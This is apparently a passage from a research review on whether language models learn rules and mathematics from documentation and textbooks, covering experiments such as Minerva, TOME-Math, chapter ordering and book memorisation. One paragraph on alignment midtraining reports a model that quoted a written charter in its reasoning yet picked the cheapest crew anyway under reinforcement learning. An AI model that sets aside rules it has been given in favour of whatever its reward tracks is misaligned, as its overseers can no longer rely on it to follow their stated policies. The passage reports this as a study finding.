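Training on the documentation barely helped, even though these models were built for programming. Training on worked examples helped far more, although the models saw only two examples of each change and two of an unrelated one. Cook and colleagues' estimate that one instruction can replace 100 examples therefore doesn't hold for a model that hasn't learned to use such instructions.

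The small models also struggled when the documentation was in the prompt, so their poor results after training aren't purely a failure to learn. Given the documentation this way, GPT-4 solved 34.1% of the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 58.7%. The task also required models to override what they already knew about a function, and MatheMagic found that this is much harder than learning the meaning of a new symbol.

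Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used much larger models and far more text. They wrote a charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. For example, it ranks the crews qualified for a voyage by fewest voyages that year, then by longest wait. They trained the models on millions of tokens of manuals, reports and other documents about the charter, then on solved assignments that covered five of its seven clauses.

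The models followed the five practised clauses almost perfectly whether or not they had read about the charter, so practice alone was enough for those clauses. For the other two, reading raised accuracy from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion weights, and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model with 27 billion. Many of the documents included worked cases. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for those two clauses with general descriptions of the same length, the gains shrank in both models.

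The same researchers also invented a programming language called Python 4 and trained models on documents describing its rules. Practice on four of the rules made models of every size, from 12 to 110 billion weights, less likely to follow four others they had only read about. Baines and colleagues found this surprising. The practice solutions never used the other four rules, which may have taught the models to leave them out.

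In both experiments the models read first and then practised on written solutions, a combination that worked badly for Cook and colleagues. Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the voyages, and reading about the charter had even less effect there. Sometimes the model quoted the charter in its reasoning and chose the cheapest crew anyway. But on every practice task in that experiment, the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so the model was never rewarded for putting the charter ahead of price. Reinforcement learning probably helps a model follow a written rule only if the reward depends on following it.

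### The sceptic's fourth step

The sceptical argument was that nothing in next-token training pushes a model to acquire a procedure that the text only describes. The evidence mostly supports this for models that had no relevant practice. Cook and colleagues' models learned little from source code alone, and Liu and colleagues' models learned almost nothing from documentation alone.

The conclusion fails for a model that has practised on other rules. During the reading step, such a model trains on the kind of text the sceptic has in mind, a description of a procedure with no outputs, and still learns to run some of the functions. The argument is based only on the loss, but what a model learns by lowering the loss also depends on its starting weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' aliases show this, since the model fitted two sets of definitions equally well but made more use of one.

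The solved problems in the practice step helped the model learn to execute code it had read, but none of them involved Blaankle. They taught the model something general about code, and it then learned the particular function by reading. Even if the model merely recalls the code and follows it line by line, that still counts as execution.

So the fourth step is roughly right about a model that has only read descriptions, but wrong as a general claim about learning from exposition.

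### How far a short program resembles a chapter

A textbook page that defines ⋆ is very close to Blaankle. Both give a name and a formula that uses arithmetic the model already knows. Euclid's method is somewhat harder because it repeats a step until the remainder reaches 0, but some of the random functions contained loops too. The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn to carry out this kind of rule without a worked example.

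A whole chapter states its rules mostly in prose, which worked much worse than code. Those rules may also depend on definitions from earlier pages or hold only under certain conditions, whereas each random function was self-contained and accepted any whole number in the range. The test problems named the function to apply, so they didn't show whether a model would recognise when a rule is relevant. They also didn't require any proofs.

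The training format was also more favourable than a book. Cook and colleagues repeated each function 30 times, each time as the answer to a different request for it by name. Continued pretraining on a chapter uses the text as printed, where a rule may appear only once, in a paragraph that calls it "this method".

A textbook may have an advantage in that it usually follows a rule with worked examples, so the early chapters could serve as practice for rules that later chapters state more briefly. But Cook and colleagues' models had 9,000 solved problems before they began reading, far more than most textbooks work through in full. A book also alternates between rules and examples, which resembles the mixed training that needed more repetitions. The exercises could make up some of the shortfall in solved problems if the model practises on them with reinforcement learning.

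### Whether pretraining already supplies the practice

A model may not need the practice step if it has already learned from its pretraining data how descriptions relate to behaviour. That data includes many rules alongside examples of their use, and programs alongside their outputs.

Pretraining seems to give models some of the ability to carry out a written rule. GPT-3 reached 17% on the chatbot tasks with paraphrased descriptions and no demonstrations. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) found that coding models fine-tuned on invented algorithms in Python could also write them in programming languages absent from the fine-tuning. This suggests that pretraining had given the models a way of representing algorithms that doesn't depend on one notation. However, being able to write an algorithm in another language doesn't mean a model can run it.

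Cook and colleagues' programming puzzles give more direct evidence. The puzzles and their solutions are common online, so Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included them. Practising on some of the puzzles clearly improved Llama's ability to work out the outputs of others, even before it was fine-tuned on the code for those others. Fine-tuning on that code then improved it further. Llama had evidently learned more about these programs in pretraining than it could use at first, although some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the style of the questions.

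*Parametric Skills* (2026) avoids relying on pretraining for this ability. It trains a separate network to convert written descriptions of skills into LoRA weights:

Φ(s) = h(g(s))

Here s is the description, g turns it into a list of numbers, and h turns those numbers into Φ(s), an addition to the main model's weights. The main model's weights stay fixed while h learns how descriptions relate to behaviour. Once h is trained, a new description needs only one pass through h instead of many training steps.

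None of these studies trained a current leading model on new rules. Such models have had much more practice than Llama 3.1 8B, including reinforcement learning on many problems, so they may not need more before training on a written rule. A researcher could test this by training one copy of a leading model on Blaankle's source code alone, and another on the same code after practice with other functions. If the original model could not run Blaankle at all and both copies ran it equally well, the model did not need the extra practice.

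## What training on mathematics textbooks has achieved

Researchers know exactly what a model has seen about an invented function like Blaankle, which fits on a few lines, but they have less control with real mathematical writing. Models train on millions or billions of tokens, often on subjects already covered in their earlier training, and are then tested on exam problems or textbook exercises. These experiments can measure how much a type of text helps, but they rarely show what a model learned from a particular page.

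### Web pages and research papers

Google's Minerva was an early success. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) took three sizes of PaLM, a general language model, and continued their pretraining on technical text. About 95% of that text came from web pages containing formulas and from papers on the preprint server arXiv. They tested the models on MATH, a set of about 12,000 school mathematics problems, and on 272 problems from MIT undergraduate science courses.

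| Weights | MATH: PaLM | MATH: Minerva | MIT courses: PaLM | MIT courses: Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Minerva's extra training consisted only of next-token prediction, so learning to predict mathematical text can make a model better at solving problems. But the text included solved problems as well as exposition. When the researchers searched the web pages for passages resembling the test problems, many of the closest matches came from homework-help sites, which post questions with their solutions.

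The researchers also checked whether Minerva had memorised the test. They took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-weight model had answered correctly with the most confidence, and found none of them in the closest matches from the web pages. They then changed either the wording or the numbers in twenty problems that the model had solved. Its accuracy was similar on the altered and original versions. Twenty problems are too few to detect a small effect, but choosing problems the model had already solved should have favoured the originals, so the similar accuracy is still good evidence against simple recall.

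Their analysis of errors covered 201 problems that the smallest model got wrong and the 62-billion-weight model got right. The smallest model's main faults were incorrect reasoning (82 cases) and incorrect calculation (70). It relied on a false fact in only 16 cases and made up a mathematical fact or equation in 4. Training on more statements of theorems would probably not have fixed most of these errors.

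Llemma, an open model from 2023, was also trained further on mathematical text. *Advancing Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later tested its seven-billion-weight version, which solved 18.9% of MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a newer model of the same size trained on about a trillion tokens, solved 59.1%. Minerva and Llemma are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that continued pretraining on mathematical text can improve problem solving.

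### Explanations or solved problems

Chen and colleagues suspected that models need practice in applying mathematics more than they need extra text about it. They continued pretraining Llama 2 separately on two datasets. Both combined the same general text with mathematical text such as web pages, but only one also included 7.2 billion tokens of problems with solutions.

| Test | General mathematical text | With solved problems |
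|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 28.2% | 47.8% |
| MATH | 9.5% | 20.1% |
| Chinese high-school entrance exam | 30.7% | 67.1% |
| Chinese college entrance exam | 8.1% | 23.0% |
| Average | 19.1% | 39.5% |

The paper gives two figures for the general mathematical text in the second set, 7.5 and 14.7 billion tokens, so that model may have had more mathematical data overall. But the researchers also compared several mixtures of the same total size. Every mixture that included solved problems beat general mathematical text alone, and mixtures with a larger share of solved problems did better. A model trained on solved problems without general mathematical text did at least about as well as the best mixture.

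Models trained this way have an advantage on the tests because the tests consist of similar problems. In the same study, other results show that a model's gains can closely follow what it practises. Adding middle-school problems to the pretraining data raised the score on the high-school entrance exam from 30.7% to 54.7% but left the college entrance exam score at 8.1%. Adding high-school problems raised the college entrance exam score to 23.0% but lowered the GSM8K score from 28.2% to 24.0%.

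Chen and colleagues also found that solved problems improved reasoning only about 60% as much when saved for supervised fine-tuning as when included in continued pretraining. Problems whose solutions took at least eight steps raised the average to 41.5%, compared with 30.8% for problems with one to three steps. But the longer solutions also supplied nearly twice as many tokens, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the gap.

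This study can't settle how much a textbook's explanations contribute, because web pages about mathematics vary in quality and don't usually build up a subject chapter by chapter. The results do suggest that someone training a model on a textbook should include the solved exercises, especially if the goal is for the model to solve more exercises.

*Learning Mathematical Rules with Large Language Models* (Gorceix, Le Chenadec and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on bare mathematical rules helps a model solve word problems. The researchers generated textbook-style exercises, such as solving a quadratic equation or isolating a variable, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them without including any word problems. They also mixed in general question-and-answer data to preserve the model's other abilities.

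In one test problem, a square swimming pool with side x and a rectangular one measuring 1 by x have a total area of 2 square metres. The model has to write x² + x = 2 and find that x = 1. Before training, it could usually write the equation but often failed to solve it because it guessed at a factorisation. Afterwards, it consistently used the discriminant, the part of the quadratic formula under the square root.

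| Word problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown side length, whole-number solutions | 14% | 39% |
| Unknown side length, other solutions | 8% | 35% |
| Three resistors in parallel | 8% | 73% |
| Five resistors in parallel | 17% | 35% |
| Price of one of two fruits | 19% | 35% |
| Price of one of three fruits | 0% | 13% |

A model can learn a rule from abstract exercises and apply it in a setting they don't cover. However, the prompt included three solved word problems, which showed the model how to set out its answer.

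The model also failed when the training equations had the form A/B and the test equations had the equivalent form A × 1/B. A person who had learned to isolate a variable would hardly notice the change. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 to expand brackets using arbitrary words as variables, as in (soccer − dog) × (blue − sky). Training with a wider range of words made the model better at expanding expressions with unfamiliar variable names. A single textbook usually keeps to one notation, so it gives a model little practice in applying a rule to other notations.

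### Solutions that leave out the reasoning

A textbook solution may omit the false starts and intermediate thoughts that led to it. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how to use such solutions. They collected 421,000 brief solutions from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 write 152,000 long chains of thought that reached the right answer.

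They trained copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a pretrained Alibaba model with 30 billion weights, on these materials in five ways. Every copy then went through the same reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of competition problems.

| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning only | 48.9% | 59.0% |
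| Brief solutions, then long reasoning | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| Brief solutions and long reasoning, mixed | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Long reasoning, then predicting tokens of the brief solutions | 50.8% | 64.2% |
| Long reasoning, then predicting sentences of the brief solutions | 51.2% | 63.6% |

The model trained on the mixture had the highest accuracy after reinforcement learning, though it had compared poorly with the other models beforehand. It had learned two incompatible ways of answering, and it sometimes skipped its reasoning or gave its answer in the wrong format. Reinforcement learning soon corrected these problems.

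By contrast, the model trained first on the brief solutions and then on the long reasoning finished below the one that had never seen the brief solutions. To find out why, the researchers retested 100 of the problems from the brief solutions after reinforcement learning. The model trained on the mixture was right 68.6% of the time, and the one trained in two stages was right 59.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that the long reasoning had overwritten some of what the model learned from the brief solutions. A model trained on a textbook first and taught to reason later could lose much of what it learned from the book in the same way.

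In Cook and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, separate stages of practice and reading worked better than a mixture. The results don't directly conflict, because their model had to learn new functions from source code, while both kinds of material here consist of solved problems.

The last two rows of the table show a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for predicting existing text. The model reads the beginning of a solution, writes some reasoning, and then predicts the next token or sentence. It earns a reward if the token matches the text, or if another model judges the sentence close enough. This method could in principle use a textbook's explanations, which ordinary reinforcement learning on exercises does not use.

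The method improved on long reasoning alone, but it gave worse results than the mixture and used more than 60 times as much computing. The reasoning also became short and repetitive. The researchers had chosen tokens that seemed hard to predict, but the model could predict nearly half of them without reasoning. Rewarding a model for predicting a mathematical text therefore doesn't ensure that it works through the mathematics.

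### Raw chapters with study instructions

In *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning*, Choi, Asif and colleagues (2025) trained models on the text of real textbooks, though the subject was medicine. Their material included 29 open textbooks and 121,489 journal articles. Before each passage, they placed one of ten instructions telling the model how to study it, for example by relating it to earlier knowledge or questioning its assumptions. They computed the loss only on the passage. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of multiple-choice medical questions.

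| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 53.6% |
| Raw text | 46.0% | 54.3% |
| Raw text with study instructions | 47.8% | 56.6% |

Training on the raw text raised accuracy by less than one point, and adding study instructions raised it by about two more. This second gain may not have come from the model following the advice. In a similar experiment with financial news, instructions that falsely warned the model that the text was wrong helped less than the study instructions, but still gave better results than no instructions. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than good advice, perhaps just from varying the text that precedes each passage.

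The researchers also trained a small model to learn functions such as f(x) + f(x)². It learned better when its context included the values of f(x). But those values are part of the calculation, so providing them is more like giving a student the intermediate results than telling the student to study carefully. The experiment doesn't show that study instructions would help a model learn from a mathematics textbook.

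### More than two thousand textbooks

The largest of these experiments with mathematics textbooks uses TOME-Math, a collection of proof questions that Fang and colleagues made from more than two thousand books. The researchers converted scanned pages to text, recovered the order of the chapters, and removed the exercises. Language models then wrote the questions. Just over half of the questions come from printed definitions, theorems and proofs, and the rest ask for steps that the books leave out.

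One of the books is Reinhard Diestel's *Graph Theory*. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and the degree of a point is the number of lines that meet there. Diestel proves that the number of points with odd degree is always even. Each line has two ends, so the degrees add up to twice the number of lines, which is even. The printed proof stops there, leaving out a last step that the proof depends on but a mathematician wouldn't need spelled out. The answer in TOME-Math includes this step. Adding an even degree doesn't change whether the sum is even, but adding an odd degree does, so there must be an even number of odd degrees.

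Fang and colleagues set aside 64 books, removed all the questions made from them, and then fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base for one epoch. They tested the model on 300 exercises from the held-out books, mostly proofs, in six university subjects. The model attempted each exercise 16 times. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reviewed every attempt eight times and rejected it if any review found a substantive error.

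Mathematicians checked a sample of 600 attempts to test the automatic grading. Their judgments matched the automatic grades 85.9% of the time, after adjustment for how the sample was chosen. About 9% of accepted attempts contained a substantive error, and about 18% of rejected attempts were acceptable. The grading was therefore somewhat too strict, but accurate enough to detect a large improvement.

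The next table compares TOME-Math with three public collections of mathematics problems and solutions. Each model started from the same pretrained weights. The average covers the held-out exercises, a second set of textbook questions, two sets of proof problems, MATH-500 and the 2026 AIME.

| Training data | Examples | Held-out exercises | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.25% | 29.17% |
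| OpenMathInstruct-1 | 1.82 million | 20.16% | 29.13% |
| MetaMathQA | 395,000 | 28.73% | 34.64% |
| MathInstruct | 262,000 | 35.87% | 41.10% |
| TOME-Math | 364,631 | 43.86% | 45.83% |

The model trained on TOME-Math solved more than three times as many held-out exercises as the original model. But training on MathInstruct, a general collection, produced about three-quarters as much improvement. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer mathematics questions properly, which a pretrained model can learn from many kinds of solved problem. The TOME-Math model scored 8 points higher than the MathInstruct model on the held-out exercises and 4.7 points higher on average. However, TOME-Math also supplied 2.7 times as many training tokens, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the textbooks themselves.

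The improvement was also uneven. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose only from 8.4% to 10.2%, well within the margin of error for a 30-problem test. Tang, Fang and colleagues' model started from the same weights and reached 54.4% on that test after training on long chains of thought, before reinforcement learning. Their model had an advantage because its training problems came from a competition website, but the difference still suggests that finished textbook proofs do little to teach a model how to search for a solution to a difficult problem.

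#### The order of the chapters

Fang and colleagues had kept track of the chapters, so they could test whether a model learns better when it is trained on the material in the book's order. They trained separate models on each of the six subjects, using the same questions in different orders. The most successful order went from early chapters to late ones and, within each stage, put the questions about missing steps first.

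When trained on the largest of three training sets for each subject, with the chapters in forward order, the models solved 50.9% of the exercises at least once in 16 attempts. They solved 42.4% with the chapters reversed and 43.2% with all the questions shuffled. The forward order was best in every subject and for every amount of training.

The effect was much weaker when the researchers trained one model on the full collection. The model trained with the complete method solved 43.9% of held-out exercises on a single attempt. Accuracy fell to 40.1% when they kept the chapters in order but no longer put the missing steps first, and to 39.9% when they shuffled everything. Chapter order alone made almost no difference on this test, although it helped by almost two points on each of the two other sets of proof problems.

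Lee and colleagues had also found no consistent benefit from putting background material first when training on research papers and court opinions. Chapter order may help most when a model trains on a small amount of material from one subject. That is closer to learning from a single textbook than training on the full collection is, but even the smallest training sets in the experiment included material from eight books.

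#### More books and other subjects

Using more books also helped. The researchers compared questions from eight books with questions from sixteen, keeping the number of training tokens the same. Using sixteen books raised the share of exercises solved at least once by 1.6 to 4.8 points, depending on the subject. This fits earlier results on rewriting for factual recall, in which a model learned more from several versions of a text than from repeating one. But sixteen books also cover more theorems than eight, so the gain may come from extra content as well as variety.

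To see whether a model learns more than the subject of its books, Fang and colleagues tested each of the six single-subject models on the other five subjects. They measured transfer from a subject s to a subject t as

T = P(s → t) / P(t → t)

where P(s → t) is the share of exercises in subject t that a model trained on subject s solved at least once in 16 attempts. The average was 0.92. In other words, a model trained on the wrong subject did about 92% as well as one trained on the right subject. Sometimes it did better. The models trained on topology and differential geometry each solved 54% of the probability exercises, compared with about 42% for the model trained on probability.

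The transfer score can overstate transfer because it counts exercises that the original model could already solve. Suppose the original model solves 40% of the exercises in a subject, and training on that subject raises this to 44%. A model that learned nothing from training on another subject would still solve 40%, giving it a transfer score of 40/44, or 0.91.

For a more direct comparison, the table uses the detailed results to show the original model's accuracy on a single attempt and the average accuracy of the five models trained on other subjects.

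| Subject of the exercises | Original model | Trained on another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 8.5% | 11.2% |
| Differential geometry | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Discrete mathematics | 13.3% | 17.4% |
| Mathematical analysis | 25.8% | 26.5% |
| Probability | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| Topology | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| Average | 13.3% | 16.0% |

Training on another subject raised scores in all six cases, but only by 2.7 points on average. Each model was trained on only about 2,000 questions, so training on more might improve scores on other subjects further.

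A topology book contains little that would directly help with a probability exercise, so the gains across subjects suggest that training taught general skills, such as setting out a proof and justifying each step, more than the content of any one book. These skills would especially help here because the grader rejected proofs with unjustified steps. But a model that improves in this way hasn't necessarily learned the theorems in its training books.

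### The contribution of stronger models

In TOME-Math, language models edited the books and added to them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced 88.9% of the questions based on printed theorems, definitions and proofs, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini produced 53.7% of the questions about missing steps. Both can already write many of these proofs without the book, so some of what the smaller model learned may have come from these two models, through the steps they added and the way they explained the rest.

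The collection's own quality checks make this a serious possibility. Fewer than half of the questions and answers clearly passed an automated check for agreement with the source text, and 28.6% failed. The training material therefore often went beyond what was in the books. The mathematics in a failed answer isn't necessarily wrong, since a correct step that the textbook left out would also lack support in the text.

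Those additions seem to matter. When Fang and colleagues left out the questions about missing steps, accuracy on held-out exercises fell from 43.9% to 38.7%, although this also removed nearly half of the collection. To test how much the textbooks themselves contribute, researchers could have the same models write proof questions on the same topics without access to any textbook. If a model trained on those questions did equally well, the books would have contributed little beyond a list of topics.

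Dong, Zhao and Xu (2026), in *From Execution to Capability*, included a control of this kind in a study of scientific programming. They examined programs that a nine-billion-weight Qwen model had got wrong, and had another model write general procedures for avoiding similar errors, such as checking array shapes. On 80 test problems, adding the procedures to the prompt raised a 27-billion-weight model's score from 15.0% to 21.3%, but the smaller model's score stayed at 8.8%. The smaller model apparently couldn't turn them into working code.

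The researchers then gave the larger model the procedures, had it write solutions, and trained the smaller model on the solutions alone. As a control, they trained another copy of the smaller model on solutions that the larger model wrote without the procedures.

| Nine-billion-weight model | All 80 problems | 30 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Trained on solutions written without procedures | 13.8% | 6.7% |
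| Trained on solutions written with procedures | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The control accounts for 5 points of the 11-point gain on all the problems, so nearly half of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. The other 6 points are some evidence that the procedures themselves helped, but the full set includes problems that the researchers used to write the procedures and choose the final model. The three models solved one, two and three of the held-out problems. On the smaller steps that make up each problem, the model trained with procedures did slightly worse than the original, at 27.9% compared with 29.3%.

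These results suggest that a practical way to teach a small model from a textbook is to have a larger model read the rules and work through many examples, then train the small model on those examples. If this worked, it would show that the small model can learn from a capable larger model that has read the book, but not that it can learn from the book alone.

### One unfamiliar book

None of these experiments trained a model on the raw text of one unfamiliar mathematics textbook and then tested it on the book's exercises. Minerva was trained on text from an enormous number of web pages and papers. Choi and colleagues used real textbooks, but mixed them with journal articles and tested medical knowledge. Fang and colleagues used mathematics textbooks and real exercises, but rewrote the text as questions and took the exercises from other books. Pulivarthi and colleagues did train on the text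 of individual books, but the books were about software and the test questions were factual.

The missing experiment could start with a textbook published after the model's training data ended. The book would also need to present a new theory, or rebuild a familiar one on unusual definitions, because a new introduction to calculus would contain little that wasn't already in the training data. The researchers would remove the exercises and their answers, train the model on the remaining text as printed, and compare its accuracy on the exercises before and after.

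They would also need the same controls as for an invented operation such as ⋆: one copy of the model trained on a different mathematics book, and an untrained copy with the relevant chapter in its prompt. Another copy could train on the book without its worked examples, to measure how much the model learns from exposition alone. A fourth could train on the model's own rewrite of the book, which would add variety without adding a stronger model's knowledge.

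Tang, Fang and colleagues' results are a reason to test every copy again after the same reinforcement learning, using problems from outside the book. Otherwise, a copy that had learned the mathematics but answered in the style of a textbook could appear to have learned nothing.

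## What current models have taken from their training text

Language models now do mathematics that no textbook contains. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

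Claude could not have copied a proof that nobody had written. But the proof doesn't show how much of Claude's ability came from mathematical text and how much from later practice with rewards. Leading models have had both, and outsiders can't inspect their data. To separate the two effects, researchers have to use models they train themselves, or older models whose weights or training text they can examine.

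### Practice with rewards and what it builds on

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained their own models with only 100 million weights. The training text was entirely generated word problems with worked solutions. For each problem, a program generated quantities that depend on one another and put them in a story about, say, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

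The researchers first trained the models by next-token prediction on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then used reinforcement learning to train them on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They measured how often a single attempt succeeded and how many problems a model solved at least once in 128 attempts. The second measure includes problems that a model can solve only unreliably.

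On problems no longer than those in the pretraining text, reinforcement learning raised only the first figure, making the models more reliable at what they could already do. On longer problems it also raised the second figure, by as much as 42%, but only when the practice problems were slightly harder than those in the pretraining text.

Another experiment tested whether practice could make up for missing text. The pretraining data included problems of every length in one story setting, but only the simplest, with two operations, or none at all in a second setting. The models then practised equally on both. With none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data in the second setting, practice did not transfer the skill to that setting. With 1%, the models learned to solve even 20-operation problems there.

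Training on more text just before reinforcement learning also helped. Zhang and colleagues added a stage of next-token training on problems at the edge of the models' ability. With the same total computing, this stage followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports a similar effect in a much larger model, Llama 3 8B, which gained more from reinforcement learning after training on text with added reasoning than after training on the raw text.

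In these experiments, the models learned the elementary steps from text and learned through practice to combine them into longer solutions. This is encouraging for learning an unfamiliar subject from a textbook, since a small amount of text made later practice possible. However, the text contained only solved problems, with no exposition. The second setting also changed only the story around familiar arithmetic, whereas a new branch of mathematics introduces new operations.

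### School mathematics, grade by grade

*MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) tested larger models on new problems covering 44 skills from kindergarten to eighth grade in the Common Core, a school curriculum that 41 US states use. A program wrote each problem in symbols, a solver computed the answer, and GPT-4 turned the symbols into words. GPT-4 then translated the words back into symbols without seeing the original symbols, and the researchers discarded the problem if the answer had changed.

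The 23 models tested include the Code Llama family, which was trained for programming, and the Llemma family, which is Code Llama after further next-token training on mathematical text. Comparing the two shows what such text can add without any practice for rewards.

| Grade | Code Llama 7B | Llemma 7B | Code Llama 34B | Llemma 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 85% | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| 1 | 92% | 90% | 94% | 96% |
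| 2 | 84% | 85% | 92% | 93% |
| 3 | 69% | 79% | 85% | 87% |
| 4 | 37% | 48% | 51% | 61% |
| 5 | 25% | 41% | 38% | 47% |
| 6 | 57% | 67% | 70% | 77% |
| 7 | 25% | 41% | 37% | 46% |
| 8 | 16% | 36% | 30% | 44% |

Training on mathematical text made little difference in the earliest grades, where Code Llama already did well. In eighth grade, which includes pairs of simultaneous equations, it more than doubled the smaller model's accuracy. The comparison is not exact if the Code Llama versions had also been trained to follow instructions, as most of the tested models had.

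Comparing the models gives a rough idea of the order in which they learn these skills. Gemma 2B, the weakest, solved 66–76% of the problems from kindergarten to second grade, but only 27% of those from eighth grade. GPT-4o, the strongest, solved at least 98% up to third grade and 64% in eighth. Stronger models differ from weaker ones mainly in the later grades, so models seem to learn the early skills first, as students do. The order doesn't match the school grades exactly, because the average model did much better on sixth-grade problems (78%) than on fifth-grade ones (59%), which include adding fractions with different denominators. The comparison also covers only finished models, and a single model may learn the skills in a different order during pretraining.

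### Books that a model can recite

Pretraining also leaves some passages in a model word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book about ten characters at a time. At every position they gave the model 50 tokens of the book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

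P(next 50 tokens) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each p is the probability of one correct token, given all the text before it. If every token has a probability of 90%, their product, which is the probability of the whole passage, is about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if this product was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

The table shows, for each of three models, how much of two novels is in passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. All three were trained on a collection that contains both books.

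| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
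| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most models had memorised very little of most books, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. It had also memorised *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that the researchers recovered a nearly exact copy of the whole book from its opening words.

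Models of similar size also differed in how much they memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Llama 3.1 70B could also reproduce more of a book when given a longer prompt, from about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50 tokens to nearly 80% with 800. A passage can therefore be stored in the weights and still be hard to retrieve, as with the biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

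To check that they weren't counting lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the Llama models' training. They found nothing above the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only famous quotations that appear all over the internet.

Those quotations suggest that a model trained once on a specialised graduate mathematics textbook may have memorised hardly any of its sentences, because few websites copy such a book. The model could still recite the book's standard definitions, because they appear in nearly the same words in hundreds of other sources.

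### Which documents shape an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents a model draws on when it solves a problem. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones to each of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. A typical factual question asked for the height of the world's tallest mountain. The mathematical questions were simple enough for the models to answer reliably. Both models were asked for the slope of a line through two points, and the smaller model was also given two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, while the larger was given linear equations. The models wrote out their steps.

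#### Estimating a document's influence

The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it from the pretraining data, train the model again, and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the result with a formula:

I(x) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here x is a document, L(x) is the model's loss on it, and f measures how probable the model makes its own answer to the question. As before, ∇ is the gradient. The Hessian matrix H describes how the gradient of the loss on the whole training set changes as the weights change. Multiplying ∇L(x) by −H⁻¹ estimates how the finished weights would have shifted if x had counted slightly more in training. Multiplying that shift by ∇f estimates how the probability of the answer would have changed.

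A positive score means the document made the answer more likely. Long answers are less probable than short ones, so the researchers divided each score by −log p, where p is the probability of the whole answer. For each question, they then ranked five million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens.

H is far too large to compute, so the researchers approximated it from 100,000 documents, treated the layers as independent, and left out the attention parts of the model, which move information between tokens. They also ignored the fine-tuning that had taught the models to follow instructions. To check that the scores were still useful, they used the same method to rank another model's fine-tuning data, removed the most influential documents and trained the model again. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

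#### Methods for mathematics, answers for facts

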